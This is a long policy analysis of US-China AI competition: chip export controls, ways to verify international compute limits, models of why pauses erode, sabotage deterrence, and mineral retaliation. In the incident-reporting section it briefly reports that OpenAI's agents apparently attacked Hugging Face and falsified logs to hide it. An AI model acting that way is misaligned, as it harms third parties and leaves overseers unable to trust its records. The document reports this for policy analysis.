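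To test whether controls speed up China's shift to its own chips, researchers would need to know what Chinese companies buy when they have a choice. The H200 licences could show this if Washington published deliveries as well as approvals, and if Beijing let companies choose freely. If a company kept buying Huawei chips while H200s were available at a reasonable price, that would be strong evidence that American sales can no longer delay the shift. Figures for Huawei's output would have to separate chips made in Chinese factories from those Huawei assembled with processors made by TSMC, since only the former show what China can make for itself.

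The February deadline may offer the best chance to measure the effect on models. Some Chinese developers rent much of their computing power abroad, while others rely more on chips at home. If the two groups had been improving at a similar rate and the first falls behind during 2027, the loss of rented chips is a likely cause. If both keep improving as before, the rule may have had little effect on progress, or the first group may have found other chips. Distinguishing between those two explanations would again require knowing how many chips each company has, which smugglers and their customers have most reason to hide.

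## Can limits on computing power be verified between rivals?

The US government cannot reliably count the AI chips in China, even to enforce its own export controls. An agreement to limit AI would need a more reliable count that also covered American chips. A state that limits its own AI needs stronger evidence than a promise that its rival is doing the same. An agreement would at least give both governments a reason to help inspectors, because neither could expect to see the other's data centres without opening its own.

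Most proposals call for checking compute, although it is only a proxy for danger, because the other ingredients of AI are harder to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, notes that electricity has many other uses and that data and algorithms take up very little space. Frontier training uses thousands of specialised chips for months, in large buildings that can draw as much power as a town. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that new chips are easier to track because there are few suppliers.

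### What inspectors would have to establish

Suppose state A declares forty large data centres and says it used them to train two models and serve customers. Inspectors for state B have to establish that A trained the models as it says, that the models obey the agreed rules, that the forty sites did no other large-scale work, and that there is no forty-first site. If they would catch a false claim about the declared sites 90% of the time but a hidden site only 20% of the time, A would cheat by building a hidden site, and the checks on declared sites would not catch it.

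Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all of these points. The layers deal only with work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a small project could go undetected.

| Layer | What it could detect | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs, models and data a chip used | Little, if the encryption holds | Present in some chips, but probably too easy to break |
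| Taps on the network | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Samples of the traffic, to a secured computer | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors and repeated calculations | Computing time that the declared work does not explain | Models and data, to a secured computer | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Trade secrets, if staff say too much | Usable soon |
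| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Trade secrets, if questions go too far | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, orders and purchases | Anything a spy can reach | Already in use |

Checks inside the chip rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can record what the chip runs and sign the record with a secret key. Some chips can also run an inspector's test on a model without letting the inspector copy the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But such features have a poor record against a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers cannot repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four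 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a computer that both states trust compares the sample with the declared work. A tap with access to all the traffic would have to sit inside equipment that manufacturers often package with the chips. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the tap is useless without the key.

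With sensors, B would combine two tests. First, it would rerun random parts of A's declared training run on its own small computer cluster, in a room where A controls everything that leaves. Then it would use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. If the meters show 100 days of full operation and the declared work explains only 70, A has to account for the other 30. But outside measurements are imprecise, and with a 5% margin of error at a site with 100,000 chips, 5,000 of them could do secret work undetected. A might also forge training records that pass the first test, a problem researchers have not fully solved.

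Methods that rely on people need no new hardware. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, and these lists probably leave out most of the staff who build and maintain the data centres. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If A used only 30 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall to 6%. Automating AI research would make such small teams more practical.

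Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet all employees regularly and in person, so that a whistleblower does not stand out. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a bill now before the US House would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. The scheme would only partly test how well whistleblowing works between states, because an engineer who exposed their own government's secret programme would risk far more than an employee who reports a smuggler.

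Staff can reveal violations unintentionally in interviews, but a small group can rehearse its story. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation, and they have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to violations. But a third country may not believe their reports, and a government may be unwilling to reveal how it got the information.

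After a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with confidence. They outlined a plausible answer to every problem they found. This is encouraging, but an outline is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived attacks by an intelligence agency. They also expect states to be able to get around the technical layers of verification until engineers make substantial progress.

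### A guard beside the chip

A more ambitious design would combine checking and enforcement. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The guarantee processor can count the operations in a training run, combine its count with those of other guarantee processors, and sign a statement that the run stayed below an agreed number of FLOP. An inspector sees the statement but not the model, the data or the exact total.

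The guarantee processor can also enforce a rule, for example by stopping a run that exceeds the limit. If anyone opens the case, the processor erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that every processor might have to install an update about every three months, and block its chip if it doesn't. This would let governments change the rules as AI develops.

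Both states would have to trust whoever makes the device. An American processor might contain a hidden switch that turns off Chinese data centres, and a Chinese one might approve forbidden work. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied having built any.

Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting all parties monitor production. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart and compare the circuits with the published plans. If one device in 1,000 had a secret alteration, examining 3,000 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A flaw in the shared design would appear in every device, but inspectors would still have to recognise it among billions of components. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design among the unsolved problems.

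Control over the updates is another difficulty. If both governments had to approve each update, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. If one approval were enough, each could approve updates that let it cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest a safer arrangement, in which one government's own machines license its chips and the other government can see every licence but cannot refuse any. The other government would then learn of a violation but could not stop it remotely.

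### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A chip's location is much easier to check than what the chip does. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that its owner has registered in Malaysia. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Because the number is random, nobody could have signed it in advance, and forwarding it to a chip further away would only make the reply slower.

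The Chinese mainland is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so this chip is not there. The same result from a server in Seoul would prove much less, because Beijing is less than 1,000 km away. The calculation assumes the signal travels by fibre. Radio signals cover almost 300 km per millisecond, so a chip connected by radio the whole way could be nearly 1,500 km from the server.

A nearby chip can be slow to reply because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. If a chip that never left Malaysia takes 40 milliseconds to answer, the test can only place it within 4,000 km, a range that includes southern China. An inspector who treated every slow reply as evidence of smuggling would accuse many honest owners.

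The test locates the secret key, which need not be in the chip. A smuggler who managed to extract the key could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer the server while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Even a reply from the chip itself does not show who is using it, so a chip that a developer in Hangzhou rents over the internet would pass.

American lawmakers are close to requiring some check on where exported chips end up, but not necessarily location verification. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill's supporters say it requires location verification. However, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March does not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch. The accounts differ because the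 bill defines the required check broadly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be a location signal, but periodic audits at the customer's site would also count.

Rehman objects that periodic audits may give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. The Commerce Department could address it by ordering random audits.

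There is also disagreement about whether the location signal is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

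On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Act would give engineers useful experience, but it covers only exported chips. It would therefore give China no information about data centres in the United States, or Washington any about chips that China makes for itself.

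### What the checks would miss

A low limit on computing power is much harder to verify than one close to the frontier, because inspectors could account for nearly all of a country's chips and still miss enough to break a low limit. If China has computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, as the Institute for Progress estimates for the end of 2026, an inspection that accounted for 99% of it would miss the equivalent of 17,000. At the speed assumed in the first section, these could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in under two days and train the 500-billion-parameter model in about seven weeks. Training a model as large as Grok 4 would take them more than two years.

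Those 17,000 chips would need about 24 megawatts, roughly as much as a large factory. Inspectors would struggle to spot such a site from the air, especially if it were underground. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement begins, or refuse to let rivals into military data centres. Satellite images and records of power use and chip sales could partly replace a visit to a military site, but they could not show what its chips were calculating.

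Washington cannot require tracking features in chips that China makes itself. Inspectors would have to count those chips as they left the factory and follow them from there. This is much easier for new chips than for chips already sold, perhaps several times.

A limit on compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. If it falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now will take about 10²² in just over four years, and will then fall below the smallest runs that MIRI's draft would monitor. If it falls sixtyfold each year, this will take less than 14 months.

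Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps home computers. Negotiators could also restrict research into better algorithms, as MIRI's draft would. Barnett thinks governments would need to do so to hold AI back for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them regularly and investigate if several disappeared from public life. Monitoring these researchers would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves.

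Developers can also spread one training run over many sites, each too small for inspectors to monitor. Five hundred clusters of 16 H100s contain 8,000 chips. If they worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four days, or in about five weeks at a tenth of that efficiency. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and looking for unusual data transfers between them, though a capable state might disguise the transfers. Whistleblowers may be the best defence, because a scheme with hundreds of sites probably involves many people.

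### Why an agreement may weaken with age

Even an agreement that both sides keep may become harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both pause work on more capable AI but continue to install chips. The follower, which is six months behind, advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying initially accounts for 81% of its progress.

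If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. But in Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months during the pause. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause has four times as many chips as one that starts on the first day, and catches up in 8.6 months. One that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed by then, but the leader has less than half the time it had at the start to discover the programme and respond.

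Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, an open race is worth 1, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. A state caught cheating in time ends up in the open race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so p must be at least 32% to make restraint the better choice. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep p at that level. Each state will pay no more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race.

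| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Longest average time to find cheating | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, and the states do better by racing. The agreement could last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. A promise by both sides to do the same amount of safety research would extend it to 25.5 months, because it makes restraint more valuable. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these.

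Similar rivals would find an agreement even harder. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the two could not sustain an agreement even on the first day, but they could start one if the cost fell by half.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the specific dates mean little. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the main example, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule would still be first to develop AI that surpasses top human experts. Being overtaken during the pause would then matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for a military operation.

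The example is also generous to the agreement in requiring only a 32% chance of detection. That is enough to deter a state that calculates as Gan assumes, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared for its survival would want a higher chance of detection. Reducing the chance of successful cheating to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either state gains from the agreement.

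The more robust result is that a pause weakens as the stock of chips grows. Freezing the stock would therefore stop the window from shrinking, unless secret work on algorithms shrank it anyway. Baker and colleagues also mention limits on chip production as a costly way to give verification more time. Such limits would be far less welcome than a cap on training, since the same chips also run AI for hospitals and businesses.

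### What inspectors could check now, later or not at all

Two governments could already verify an agreement to switch off named data centres for a short time, because inspectors can see whether a building has power without learning anything about the models in it. Barnett treats such a shutdown as a last resort because it also stops all useful work at those sites. Governments could also exchange lists of their largest data centres and check them with visits and satellite images. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could help the other side choose targets. With interviews and protection for whistleblowers, such an exchange would probably reveal a large violation at a known site, but it could easily miss a few thousand chips elsewhere.

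A cap on training that lets people keep using existing AI would take years to prepare. Inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use while the chips were running, without stealing the models. They would also need a register of chips, secured computers for their tests, and sensors or guarantee processors that had survived serious attempts to defeat them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure. Work has started on a small scale. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors in 2024, less than the price of 150 H100s.

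*The Closing Window* argues that governments should start preparing before they know whether they want an agreement. Barnett works for MIRI, which favours a halt, but he asks only whether a halt would still be possible if governments later decided they needed one. He recommends tracking chips now, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and talking to China. Some of the changes he fears, such as the spread of better algorithms, are almost impossible to reverse, and nobody can say in advance when they will have gone too far for a halt to work. This uncertainty favours measures such as a chip register, which would be useful even if governments never agreed to a halt, though it does not show that the deadline is close.

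No known method could verify a permanent limit on compute, because algorithms keep improving. There is also no known way to verify a ban that covers small projects and secret research, or for a state to prove that it has deleted a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few can run the finished model. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. Even if the owner erased every copy, its rival could not know. Barnett therefore thinks stopping such a model from being trained would be far less costly than containing it afterwards, which would mean watching every small cluster that could run it.

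## Where the measures help or undermine one another

In November 2026 the United States restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Three days after announcing the rule, it discussed limits on military AI with China's president. Governments usually combine measures in this way, and one measure can make another easier or harder to carry out.

### Chip denial and later monitoring

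Chip controls give Washington something to bargain with. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provided about a third of the compute that Chinese developers could use for frontier training, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. That estimate is about three times what the Institute for Progress's figures imply, and ChinaTalk calls its own numbers illustrative. Still, Chinese companies clearly feel the loss. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

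The same American controls make a later agreement harder to monitor if they lead Chinese developers to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. American companies have sales records for Nvidia's chips and could add location checks to new ones. For Chinese chips, inspectors would need the measures listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), such as records of every transfer along the supply chain, and cameras, interviews and inventory audits inside the factories. Beijing would have to let foreign inspectors into factories that the American controls are meant to hold back.

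Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of the American chips in China and 80% of the Chinese ones. If China has 2 million chips and 70% of them are American, the inspectors miss 190,000. If export controls cut the American share to 20%, they miss 340,000. Controls would also reduce the total, but it would have to fall to about 1.1 million for the inspectors to miss only 190,000 again. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much worse the count of Chinese chips is than the count of American ones.

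Controls also affect where the chips are. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Outsiders can watch three large sites in Malaysia far more easily than scattered clusters in China. Some of those clusters already contain smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. China would have to declare these chips under a later agreement, so their owners would probably need Washington to promise not to punish them for what they revealed.

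Enforcing the controls could also help later inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, and for what, but provide no means of doing so. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be ready in about a year and suggests that they could also help monitor an international agreement.

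China may be building its own chip industry regardless of which chips the United States lets it buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the decision to sell H200s does not appear to have changed this effort. If so, denying China finished chips hinders future inspectors less than the example suggests. Controls on chipmaking tools may even help inspectors. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that these controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking capability, and a smaller industry makes fewer chips for inspectors to count.

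### A lead and an agreement

A state that is ahead has chips and technology to offer its rival, but it also has more to lose by agreeing to stop racing. Suppose a race carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both states with nothing, and otherwise the winner gets 100. An agreement removes the risk and lets them divide the 100. A leader that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning if there is no disaster expects 72 from racing (90% × 80% × 100), so it will not accept less. A follower that shares this view expects only 8, so an agreement leaves another 20 for the two to divide.

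But the follower may be more optimistic. If it gives itself a 40% chance of winning, it demands at least 32. Together the demands total 104, so no division satisfies both states. A dispute about the lead can therefore prevent an agreement, even though a long lead need not. Chris McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which suggests that this lead is disputed. If both states put the risk of disaster at 25% instead, their demands fall to 67.5 and 30, and a deal becomes possible again. This is a good reason to discuss risks before limits. Comparable tests of each side's models could also settle some of the disagreement about who is ahead, although states that learn they are close may race harder.

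The terms also matter, because a freeze on current positions suits the leader, whereas the follower may see it as accepting defeat. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers have historically sought advantage through arms control alongside disarmament and stability, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A leader may therefore sign if the limits also cover something its rival does well. The United States might, for example, accept a cap on training if China restricted the release of its most capable open models.

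A longer lead can also make an agreement seem unnecessary. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. A lead long enough to cut the second figure to 5% would make waiting safer than building, but the United States could then wait without offering China anything to do the same. The United States may also prefer to use its lead to build superintelligence first. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will dominate for a century. A government that believes this will not give up its lead in exchange for a rival's promise.

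### Sabotage threats and inspection

Under MAIM, the proposal to deter a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage, inspections are supposed to prevent attacks based on false alarms, but they can also show an attacker where to strike. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem has been the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state a large military advantage, and sometimes no form of monitoring can do both.

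Suppose an agreement would let state B inspect state A's data centres. Keeping the agreement is worth 50 to B, while sabotage is worth 40 because many attacks would fail. If inspectors learn how each site gets its power and who guards it, the value of sabotage may rise to 55. B would then gain more by signing, inspecting the sites and attacking them than by keeping the agreement. A can foresee this, so it refuses to sign. Narrower inspections that raised the value of sabotage only to 45 would be safe for A, but B would accept them only if they still caught cheating often enough.

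In the most troubling case, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but the visits would also reveal how he protected himself. The United States was secretly helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive visits to protect the regime, while senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. This mistake contributed to the 2003 war. Hendrycks and Khoja would make a similar inference about a state that refused to negotiate and fortified its AI project, although such a state might only fear the sabotage they recommend threatening.

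The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the superpowers check compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided that it could not accept such visits itself. The later plan gave inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides knew that some violations might escape detection. A device that confirms an AI training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model, would follow the same principle. But a saboteur could exploit a device attached to a data centre's network, so the state being inspected would need to be sure that the device only sends out the agreed report.

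Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in plain sight, but not aircraft, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production. AI in general resembles aircraft, but *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be more like a warship because it would need the very largest data centres. The paper suggests keeping these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors see less of the armed forces. It concedes that the comparison would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or train with far fewer chips.

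### Domestic rules and the incident channel

A government cannot warn its rival about an accident it has not heard of. Paul Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the reports. A government therefore needs some domestic regulation to exchange warnings with a rival, even if it thinks regulation helps the rival win.

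The White House Accord does not meet this condition, because it allows a report to go no further than the company's own board. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but usually allows them 15 days, which is far too long if Beijing is deciding whether an attack has begun. The EU's duty to report serious incidents is closer to what the channel needs. This duty is a small burden compared with a limit on training, and it does not require a company to hold back a model.

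If companies voluntarily told their government about 40% of serious incidents and the government passed on 80% of those, the rival would hear of only 32%. A law that raised company reporting to 90% would raise the rival's share to 72%. But no law can make a company report an incident it has not noticed. For example, the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI found only a week later that its own agents were probably responsible.

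VOA, citing Reuters, adds that those agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A government that attached technical logs to a notice, as suggested earlier, could therefore pass on a forged record without knowing it. Reporting rules would have to require logs that the AI system cannot alter. They would also have to protect what companies disclose, since a developer that expects its report to reach Beijing has a reason to leave out the most useful details.

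### Chip controls and minerals

China has answered American technology controls by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers and armies need. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, and it later extended the requirement to antimony and some graphite products, according to Diario Libre's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026). In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36% of its antimony, according to American estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

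The dispute over rare earths began in April 2025, when China required export licences for seven of them after Trump announced his global tariffs. In October it added five more and extended its controls to some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover chips made in Taiwan. After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce, China suspended for a year both the October controls and its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony.

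Both suspensions were due to lapse in November 2026. On 9 November China extended the pause on the October rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A week later Washington announced its rule on rented compute. China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Yet on 24 November, four days before the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to return, the ministry extended its suspension until 27 January.

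China has kept export controls in place. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that exports to American military users remain banned. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licence requirements also continue. The April 2025 licences for seven rare earths are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), an unsigned brief. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing again reserved the right to respond.

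China may only have postponed its retaliation for the chip rule. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that restoring the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce, and that China has an incentive to preserve its relationship with Trump because his administration is divided over further chip controls. The threat of restoring them can limit American policy even if China never acts on it, because each new chip control has to be worth the risk of a mineral shortage. But using the threat also weakens it, because buyers start looking for other suppliers. American officials are urging other countries to find new sources of minerals, and Chinese companies are turning to Huawei for the same reason.

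### What each framework needs

In the table, "rival" means the state or states whose behaviour the framework is meant to influence.

| Framework | Needs from the rival | Cost at home | Effect on individual rights | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based rules | Companies that want European customers | Compliance, hardest on small firms | Strong protection, but not from military AI | The rival's laboratories sell nothing in Europe |
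| Selling technology | Willingness to keep buying | Loans, and possibly a shorter lead | Depends on the buyer's laws | The rival uses the chips to catch up |
| Denying chips | No consent, but allies must help | Lost sales and mineral shortages | Little direct effect | Smuggling, or a lead that nobody uses for safety |
| Threatening sabotage | A visible project and fear of losing it | Data centres left open to attack | Attacks could cut off services people need | A false alarm, or a limited attack that grows |
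| Limited agreements | Prompt and honest notices | Reporting duties and some secrecy | Some protection from accidents | A quarrel closes the channel |
| Verified limits | Access to chips, factories and staff | Slower AI and intrusive checks | Restrictions on researchers | Hidden chips, better algorithms or withdrawal |
| China's proposal | American tolerance of Chinese suppliers | Training and infrastructure for partners | Protects states more than their citizens | Members gain a supplier but little capacity |
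| Middle-power coalition | A need for its markets or machines | Possible loss of the best models | Perhaps weaker than current EU law | Members accept separate deals |

### Denial combined with deterrence

A government could deny chips to its rival and threaten to sabotage any project that still came close to dominance. This combination needs no treaty, and the United States has already begun restricting chips. Supporters of the combination must assume that the chip controls will hold. ChinaTalk estimates that for every ten percentage points of rented compute the November rule stops, China's frontier compute would be delayed by just over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping about half would therefore gain the United States five or six months.

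Enforcement is the largest unknown in that estimate. The exemption for recommender systems could prove wide, because the operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. Trump also helped Jensen Huang return as head of Nvidia on 23 November, less than two weeks after Huang resigned, and this made ChinaTalk doubt whether the Commerce Department would enforce the rule. The department has, however, given itself ways to put pressure on other countries. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says it may consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

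The two measures also work against each other. A threat of sabotage deters China only if restraint leaves it better off than an attack on its project would. The more successfully the United States denies China chips, the less China has to lose. China can also threaten sabotage, and if the controls widen the American lead, it has more reason to attack American data centres. Anyone who combines the two measures must therefore assume that China will accept second place rather than take large risks to avoid it, that the allies will put up with mineral shortages, and that American developers will use the time gained to make AI safer.

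### Controls traded for verified limits

Alternatively, the United States could relax its controls in return for limits that both countries can check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a system in which participating states would regulate their own developers, register their advanced chips and follow an international agency's safeguards. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also allow such a trade, because states could keep making and using chips under supervision.

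Washington would have to offer something China wants. Brookings reported that by mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had bought no H200s under the new licences, because Beijing objected. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that smuggling and more efficient algorithms make American chips less of a chokepoint. But Chinese companies do want computing power abroad. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Access to those chips, or to more advanced ones, would probably be a better offer than H200s for use in China.

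Inspectors would also have to be ready before the offer lost its value. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. MIRI concedes that research on verification is at an early stage. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that checks need not be perfect when mutual restraint is far better than a race. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If a state that races alone gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0, holding back is worthwhile when the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds one in nine. (The paper's table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which does not fit its argument.) A government that thinks winning the race is worth far more than 2 would demand much stronger evidence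 that its rival will hold back.

American politics is a further obstacle. NDTV quotes an analyst at the International Crisis Group who expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. A president who relaxed the controls could therefore face opposition from the start. Even if Congress agreed, China might take the chips and then leave the agreement.

Washington could reduce that risk by relaxing the controls in stages. It could let Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 100,000 more H100s each month, but only after a successful inspection. China could then gain no more than one month's instalment by cheating before the next visit. If Washington allowed all 1.2 million at once, China would have the full amount before the inspectors had proved reliable. Keeping the chips in Malaysia would also help, because Washington could have the service cut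 off, which it cannot do with chips in Shenzhen.
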